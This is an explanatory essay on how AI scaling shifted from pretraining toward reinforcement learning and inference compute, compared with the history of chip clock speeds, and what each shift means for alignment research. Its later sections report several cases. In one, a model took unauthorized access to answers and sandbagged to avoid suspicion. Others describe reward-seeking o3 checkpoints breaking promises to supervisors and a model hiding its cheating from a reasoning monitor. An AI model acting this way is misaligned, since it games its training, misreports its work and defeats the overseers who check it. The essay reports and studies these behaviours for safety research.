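S-curves are usually hard to extrapolate before they bend, so Khatri and colleagues waited for the bend. They fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half.

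But the ceiling could be moved, like the old limits on optical lithography. Computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger base model and longer answers also raised it. Other choices, such as how to average the rewards, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling.

Some of the flattening also comes from the measure, because scores on any fixed set of problems have a maximum. A developer who adds harder problems starts a new curve, but the study provides little evidence about how many such curves could follow one another.

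### Little information and few suitable tasks

A pass-or-fail grade carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, one grade provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10% and only 0.08 when it is 1%. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides a correction. At a loss of 1.94, the prediction for the Chinchilla model described earlier, a token carries about 2.8 bits, so 10,000 tokens of text carry 28,000 bits. A 10,000-token attempt at a problem returns at most one. Toby Ord, who doubted the shape of OpenAI's loss curve, estimated in 2025 that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

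The arithmetic in this comparison is sound, but not all bits are equally useful. Most of what a model learns from a page of text concerns word choice and incidental facts, while a grade concerns exactly the ability that the developer wants. DeepSeek's R1 is strong evidence that information per hour does not determine progress. Its training after V3 used about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3, and raised the index score by 6.6 points.

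The problem still grows with the length of the task. An agent that works through a million tokens of programming and then passes or fails its tests yields the same single bit of feedback. Developers can get more by grading intermediate steps, but then they need a reliable way to judge unfinished work.

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks of the right difficulty. In DeepSeek's formula, a question is useless for training if the model always or never solves it, because every attempt then gets the average score. As a model improves, its old tasks become useless, and someone has to make harder ones with graders that the model cannot fool. This has become expensive. In 2025, Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion over a year on simulated workplaces and other training environments, according to The Information.

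### A gain that came only once

Reinforcement learning also grew quickly because it started small. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning costs 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning computation together only double the cost of training, but the next one is a major investment. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes one of the cheap increases. OpenAI raised both training computation and reasoning at answering time by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 and said it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

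Once the budgets are equal, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as training as a whole. Total training computation for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. Between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase in both inputs accompanied a gain of 4.4 points on Epoch's index. The same gain every 18 months would be about 3 points a year.

The scores did not slow down like that. OpenAI's standard models gained about 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 12 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Better training methods must have contributed a good deal, and by early 2026 pretraining was improving again. The calculation is rough because it estimates the gain from one pair of models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that larger reinforcement-learning budgets alone did not sustain the trend.

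### The cost of each answer

Inference-time scaling can be very expensive. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, with six attempts at each puzzle and a cost of about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts it scored 88%, halving the failures. This took 172 times the computation, which at the same rate would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle.

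Time is another constraint. A model can run many attempts in parallel, but it has to generate each chain of reasoning in order. At 100 tokens a second, a 100,000-token chain takes about 17 minutes, no matter how many processors are available.

Ord has made the most detailed case that these costs matter. He estimated from OpenAI's o1 charts that raising the AIME score from about 20% to 80% took either 100 times as much computation at inference or 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. He also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and attributed most of its improvement to longer answers rather than better use of each token. In a later essay, he used METR's data to argue that the cost of completing longer tasks was rising steeply, and that some models' hourly cost was approaching that of people who could do the same work. If so, trends in what models can do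 would be misleading about what they can do affordably.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* defends the opposite view. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies AI safety.) A reader of the post proposed a simple test, which is to compare how fast the inference cost doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, or eightfold a year. The result depends on the cost of a task at that horizon:

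- If the cost doubles every three months, it rises 16-fold a year, and an hour's worth of human work becomes twice as expensive to automate.
- If it doubles every four months, the cost per hour stays the same.
- If it doubles every six months, it rises only fourfold, and the cost per hour falls by half.

A higher cost per task therefore doesn't by itself show that progress is unsustainable, because the tasks are also longer. OpenAI's own comparison also supports Redwood's argument, since o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and latency. Some of the improvement must have come from training rather than longer answers.

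Ord and Redwood may both be partly right, because the most capable model is expensive when it appears, but the price of a fixed level of capability has been falling by roughly 90% a year. If a task costs $1,000 when a model first manages it and a person would charge $100, the model becomes competitive about a year later, so the cost of inference delays widespread use but doesn't prevent it. For a rare and valuable task, such as an important mathematical proof, a buyer might pay the initial price.

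### How developers divide their computation

DeepSeek has published the clearest figures for how training computation is split between stages. The reinforcement learning and related steps that produced R1 used about 5% as much computation as training V3. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. xAI's figure for Grok 4 was about 100%, so the ratio varied widely between companies in the same year.

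Serving users takes another large share of computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $2 billion to run models for users. Most of the remaining $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models, and a minority paid for the final training runs of released models. The leading American companies do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown for their 2026 models.

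Even with full access to the accounts, the division would depend partly on definitions. Reinforcement learning consists largely of having the model answer questions, so it uses the same hardware and software as inference, and faster inference makes training cheaper. Developers can also add a reasoning model's best answers to the next model's pretraining data. The computation that produced those answers would count as reinforcement learning or inference, although some of the benefit would appear later as a lower pretraining loss.

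## How closely does the AI shift match the chip record?

Chip engineers knew that clock speeds had a real limit but misjudged when they would reach it. In AI, several people quickly noticed that pretraining had slowed at OpenAI, but the limit they blamed for the slowdown has not held so far. Both groups had heard of the approach that came next and underestimated it.

### Forecasts that text would run out

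*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known forecast of a limit on pretraining. The first version predicted that high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, would run out before 2026. By the June 2024 revision, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections, so the usable supply was much larger.

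The revised forecast compares that supply with demand:

1. The web pages that search engines index contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
2. After removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of this text without losing much performance.
3. Training on the same text several times is worth as much as having up to five times more of it.
4. Together, these adjustments give an effective supply of around 400 trillion tokens.
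5. The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

At that rate, demand reaches the supply after

$$\frac{\ln(400/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

or in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of 2026 to 2032. Because demand grows exponentially, even a large error in the supply has a modest effect on the date. Ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer.

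It is too early to judge the forecast date, but demand for data seems to be on or ahead of the trend. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, when the trend implied about 24 trillion. Patel and Han also note that leading models train on up to 100 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would use 18 trillion tokens at the usual ratio and about 180 trillion, almost half the supply, at 100 times that ratio. A data shortage could therefore affect even training runs of moderate size.

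Villalobos and colleagues suggested that progress could continue after the text ran out if developers generated synthetic text, learned from other kinds of data or used data more efficiently. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the labs now use synthetic data widely, but they did not test how far it can extend a body of text. They warn that pretraining progress would lose its main driver if synthetic data added little, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

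### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left earlier that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall".

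A month later, Sutskever told a large AI conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He suggested agents, synthetic data and inference-time computation as possible successors.

The press reports were right about the following year at OpenAI, when Orion became GPT-4.5 and the company went back to smaller models. The journalists' sources also knew things that no published data would have revealed. But the reports were a poor guide to the limit of pretraining, since OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026.

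Sutskever's forecast is harder to score. It had no date, and "as we know it" fits almost any outcome, because pretraining on synthetic text with new methods could count as something different. All three successors to pretraining that he named did become important, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months before he spoke. Altman was right about pretraining in the long run, but anyone who relied on his post would have expected too much from OpenAI's next few base models. Raschka came closest, by his own account, because he kept saying in 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring".

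Asking why OpenAI had stopped scaling would have helped. In 2025 reinforcement learning was a much cheaper way to improve a model than a larger pretraining run, and the company's hardware made very large models expensive to serve. Both conditions were temporary. Reinforcement learning loses its cost advantage as its budget approaches that of pretraining, and newer servers can hold larger models. Some commentators argued at the time, for these reasons, that the balance would shift back toward pretraining.

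### Who foresaw reasoning models

Researchers had shown years earlier that computation at answering time could replace training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. The networks trained with searches of 64 positions, and Jones then tested them with searches of 1 to 512.

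On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation $C$ replaced about a 15-fold increase in test computation $T$. Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, the combinations that play equally well follow

$$T \propto C^{-1.18}$$

A network with a hundredth of the training therefore needs about 225 times as much search. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that the exchange rate between them was so close to even. He thought this was because a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. Jared Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve five years later, had suggested the experiment.

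The exchange rate also helps explain why companies were slow to use the idea. Suppose the same rate applied to a language model that takes $10^{25}$ operations to train and $4 \times 10^{13}$ to write a short reply. Cutting the training by a factor of ten would save $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations but add $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ to each reply, so 16 billion replies would use up the saving. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, which would have taken about a week to reach that total. Extra computation per answer makes more sense for hard problems that few people ask about.

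Similar evidence soon appeared for language models. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second model to pick the best. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's data and accurately extrapolated how playing strength would rise with more search. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI reviewed several ways to trade training compute for inference compute, and found that inference could replace the most training when answers were easy to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to use millions of tokens of reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview that September.

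None of this work established how large the successor's gains would be. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) concluded that the field still had no general scaling law for inference. The methods differ too much, and the gains depend on how hard the problem is and how reliable the feedback is.

General forecasters largely missed the effect. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

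Ignorance of inference-time scaling can't explain all such errors, however. In 2021, professional forecasters hired by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% in mid-2022. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% by taking a vote among many attempts, but it scored 33.6% even with a single attempt, so most of the error came from underestimating progress in training.

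| Forecast | Limit | Date | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: public text fully used between 2026 and 2032 | Undecided | Demand on or ahead of the trend | Synthetic data, now in wide use |
| November 2024: large training runs disappoint | Wrong from 2026 | Right about the next year at OpenAI | Reasoning models, already on sale |
| December 2024: pretraining "as we know it" will end | Has not held so far, but loosely worded | None given | Right, but three months after o1-preview |
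| 2021–2023: search and repeated attempts can replace training | None claimed | None given | Right, one to three years ahead |
| 2022: at most a 9% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | None claimed | Too late | Missed |

### Where the comparison holds

In both industries, further progress came from a different input. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, while the loss of its base models fell by only 0.014. Both shifts were quick. Intel brought dual-core chips to ordinary computers about a year after it canceled its next Pentium 4, and OpenAI released a reasoning model 18 months after GPT-4.

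Both successors also helped some users much more than others. Extra cores did little for programs whose steps must run in order, and reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. A company whose work is hard to check might have noticed less of the 2024 and 2025 acceleration than benchmark results would suggest.

In both cases, measuring a single component also gave a misleading picture of overall progress. Clock speeds made computing look stagnant after 2005. Pretraining loss at first did not reflect the gains from reasoning models, then fell quickly without a matching rise in OpenAI's index scores.

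There is also no reliable way to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki has now made such a prediction. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's internal model was at 0.732, so at the 2026 rate a model could reach that range within months. But his prediction doesn't name a task, so people could disagree about whether he was right.

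Finally, engineers knew about the successor well before it became important. Intel engineers forecast multicore chips 16 years before they became common, and Jones's experiment came three and a half years before o1-preview. In both cases, people treated the successor as an extra when they should have asked what would happen if it received most of the investment.

### Where it breaks down

The largest difference is that pretraining recovered, while clock speeds never returned to their old growth rate. Someone who relied on the chip comparison in December 2025 and expected OpenAI's loss to keep falling at its rate since GPT-4, about 0.010 a year, would have forecast a loss of 0.879 for November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, so the actual fall was about 14 times the predicted one.

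The causes of the two stalls explain much of this difference. Each involves something that designers can't change: the thermal voltage for transistors and the unpredictability of text for pretraining. Engineers had measured the thermal voltage long before it mattered, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. Developers can change most of the other inputs to pretraining by filtering text better, creating more of it, and improving the model and the training procedure.

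Patel and Han add that better model designs have helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, since big runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Such a design problem can look like a limit until someone solves it. Filtering can go too far, because a model given only the best text has to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection.

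Pretraining has so far behaved more like optical lithography than like clock speed. Lithography passed its predicted limits as lenses and materials improved. The first forecast of a text shortage failed in a similar way, when better filtering made ordinary web pages more useful. Later limits may not all move, because large training runs are also constrained by power and money, and better filtering does not increase the supply of either.

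The two industries also differ in what they publish. Anyone could check the chip roadmap's clock forecast against the roadmap's own power limit. Outsiders couldn't do a similar check for pretraining because, as Kaplan notes, labs rarely share their loss data. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

More openness might not have produced better forecasts, given how wrong the public roadmap was, but it would have made the errors easier to find. In 2024 and 2025, outsiders could not tell a failed training run from a decision to sell smaller models, and the two have very different implications for the next release.

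A shared measure could also change what companies do. The roadmap set targets that chipmakers tried to beat. Pachocki proposes using loss as a limit instead, which labs would agree not to pass until they can monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that labs would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning. The chip record makes this plausible, since designers who could no longer raise clock speeds soon found other ways to use their transistors.

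### AI systems that speed up AI research

Chip designers have long used computers to design better computers, but this did not keep clock speeds from stalling. Their software automated particular steps, such as arranging circuits on a chip, while people still decided what to build. AI systems may be able to take over far more of the research that improves them.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold speed-up mentioned earlier. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused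 about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

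dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Under this reading there is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. nostalgebraist offers a different objection, described earlier, that Anthropic may simply have received the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

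Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than an analysis of public scores alone, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Suppose that growth in training computation and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with the same growth in computation, requires methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for their experiments. If progress in methods $m$ depends equally on research labor $L$ and experimental computation $X$, then

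$$m \propto \sqrt{L \times X}$$

and tripling $m$ with the same $X$ takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same formula gives only about three times as much labor.

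Even forecasters who specialize in this feedback did not expect it so soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of their group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and they call it "very unexpected". In August 2026 the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human researchers before 2029. By November all of them thought it likely in 2027. A change of this size after one report suggests their dates are still quite uncertain.

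Shortly after OpenAI's models solved a large number of mathematics problems, Pachocki wrote that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027. "Conceivably" is not a probability, so his statement can't be scored like the clock forecasts. His claim about the cause is testable, though, because researchers could check whether AI systems supplied the main ideas.

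There is some evidence that agents could speed up AI research. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel that much of the past progress in training data came from trying different mixtures of text and measuring the results. Agents could run many such experiments.

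But a computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes or hours, whereas a new pretraining method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Large experiments take a great deal of computation, so even researchers who work faster would have to wait for the results. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A burst of pretraining advances in 2027 is therefore plausible, but the success in mathematics is only modest evidence for it.

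### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson from chips is to ask who could change each input behind a claimed limit, and how much that would cost. For pretraining in 2025, this would have meant asking about filtering, synthetic text, model design and the price of serving large models. The answers would have supported predicting a pause at least as much as a permanent stall.

It also makes sense to look for the next successor among methods that already work on a small scale. Jones used only about 600 GPU-hours, including the test matches. Such a search would produce many candidates that never matter, as happened with computer memory, so it is better for preparing several options than for choosing one.

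A scaling trend that stalls can resume. Clock speeds hit a limit that held, but that case was unusual, and alignment researchers who assumed in 2025 that pretraining was finished would have been wrong within months. The long delays in the chip record are also a poor guide to the pace of AI shifts. Extreme ultraviolet lithography arrived 11 years late, while AI progress shifted toward reinforcement learning and then partly back to pretraining in under four years.

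Statistical forecasts also need more caution here because they assume a steady average rate of progress. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate depends on the level already reached, and extrapolation will tend to underestimate progress. It could also miss the next limit, because faster research would use up the supply of text, chips or electricity sooner.

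## What does each way of scaling change for alignment research?

How a developer scales its models affects how they behave. Pretraining gives a model habits copied from text, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Extra computation at answering time doesn't change the model, but gives it more chances to succeed or do harm. Many safety methods act on only one of these stages, so a change in how developers scale can make a method more useful or nearly useless.

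### Pretraining: behavior learned from text

A base model learns facts from its training text, and it learns how people expect AI systems to behave from the novels, news and research papers in that text. As a result, it may be able to explain how to make a weapon, or it may act like the deceptive machines described in that text. Researchers have tried to prevent both by changing the training text.

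In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model compile a list of warning terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The other filter used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last stage of training, and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

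The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of four answers scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could guess, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

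Filtering helped most against people who try to put the knowledge back. Anyone can train a downloadable model further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, though this was still a modest attack that took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good data than computing power, since the dataset and tests used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make.

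The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. They answered well when the prompt included the summary of a relevant paper, so a model with web search could look up what it never learned. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics, stopped models from using information in the prompt. But no defense worked when someone both trained the model further and supplied a relevant text. A company that runs its own models could benefit from their ability to use supplied text by giving only trusted users access to a library of sensitive papers.

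Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic text and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere in the training data.

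To change a model's tendencies, developers may do better to add text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models the same size as O'Brien's. One learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic articles, lectures and stories about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI systems misbehaved in the text added for one model and behaved well in the text added for the other.

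Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

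| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the other questions makes simple memorization unlikely. But choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too weak to attempt such a task.

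The effect survived some later training. The researchers trained all four models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read stories about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so models don't simply become what they read. It may be easier to train away a behavior that a model has learned to represent clearly.

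Developers could use this method without restarting pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training, the misalignment rate after the later stages was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added ten times as many throughout. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which now takes a large share of training at some companies.

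### Reinforcement learning: behavior that earns reward

If a habit that the developer never meant to encourage is common in successful attempts, reinforcement learning strengthens it too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight $w$ and rescales the total, the average level of a trait $s$ changes by

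$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

A trait spreads if responses that have it earn more than the average reward. For example, a model might try to guess what the grader checks in 10% of its attempts, and succeed in 60% of those attempts but only 40% of the others. If training weights each kind of attempt by its success rate, one round raises the share of guessing to 14%, and ten rounds raise it to 86%. The equation closely matched such changes in the study's simulations, and a trait that no response displayed could not spread.

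By this arithmetic, changes to pretraining might only delay the guessing habit. If better text cut the habit from 10% to 1% before reinforcement learning began, it would be back at 10% after about six rounds. To prevent its return, the developer would have to remove the habit completely or fix the reward.

Real training may be more forgiving. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the same organization as Tice's study, uses a simple model to illustrate "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an AI practices its common behaviors more often than its rare ones, so the common ones collect more reward. If an honest way of solving problems is common at the start, it could therefore take over before a rare dishonest one gets established.

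The best-known failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A programming model might skip a difficult test instead of fixing the code. Anthropic described a more elaborate case involving Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

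Reward-seeking is a broader tendency to work out what the grader wants and do that, whatever the user or developer wants. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader:

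1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents stating that the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much the behavior followed the grader's supposed preference.

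The tests had to put the grader in conflict with someone else, because a helpful model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might realize it was being tested. They first tried the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

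The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Behavior changed much less over the run when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, so later checkpoints were probably not just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four tests the researchers analyzed most closely, and results were mixed on the other two.

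Another test measured honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looks very honest in the right-hand column, but its honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. These were unfinished models, so the released o3 may have behaved better.

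Evidence from other models is less consistent. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two open models before and after training that rewarded cheating. On one coding habit, the shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This is a mild counterexample, because Olmo 3 is a small project compared with o3 and vigji did the work during a training course. Still, the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking rests largely on one run at one company.

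Theory gives some reason to expect the effect to grow. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to split the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it. It predicts that, for the same computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

To see why, suppose a developer can run a million attempts. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 100,000 attempts, enough for the model to build habits suited to it. With 10,000 kinds, each gets only 100. A specialized habit then gets little practice, but working out what the grader checks can increase reward in all million attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found that even a strategy that is very rare at first can become dominant if training is varied enough. As a reader of *Physics of RL* commented, this mainly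 depends on practice in one environment strengthening the strategy in others.

If this is right, it weakens the usual remedy for shortcuts, which is to add training tasks on which the shortcut fails. Tracking the grader never fails as long as the model correctly infers what the grader rewards. Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that doing so does not also teach it to defy instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this can help well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward as reward-seeking ones. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial solution that can still have unwanted effects.

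Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining might cause a shift toward reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

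This evidence is preliminary. Flawed environments do cause problems, but developers can fix them, and the incidents do not show how an equally capable model would have behaved if its abilities had come from better pretraining. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach honesty and caution, so the risk depends on what they reward as well as on how much reinforcement learning they do.

### Inference: reasoning that people can read

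Making more attempts at a problem can bring out a model's rare tendencies. Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly in 1% of attempts, and in another 0.1% writes a program that passes the tests by cheating. If the user keeps the first program that passes, about 9% of the accepted programs will be cheats. If the model solves a harder problem properly only once in 10,000 attempts and cheats at the same rate as before, about 91% will be. More attempts do not improve these proportions, so the user needs a better checker.

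Inference-time scaling also brings a safety benefit, because most reasoning models write out their steps in ordinary language. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about 40 other researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes called this a new but fragile opportunity. A model can do only limited computation per token, so it has to use the text as a scratchpad on hard problems, and anyone who reads it may see a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

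An OpenAI experiment earlier that year illustrates both parts of the description. Bowen Baker and colleagues had one model monitor another for reward hacking on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalized the monitored model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so.

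Korbak and colleagues listed several other ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning:

- Rewarding only final answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning clear, and it may drift into shorthand.
- Training on the final answer can affect the reasoning too, since the same network writes both.
- New designs might reason in internal numbers instead of words.

They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider this when choosing training methods.

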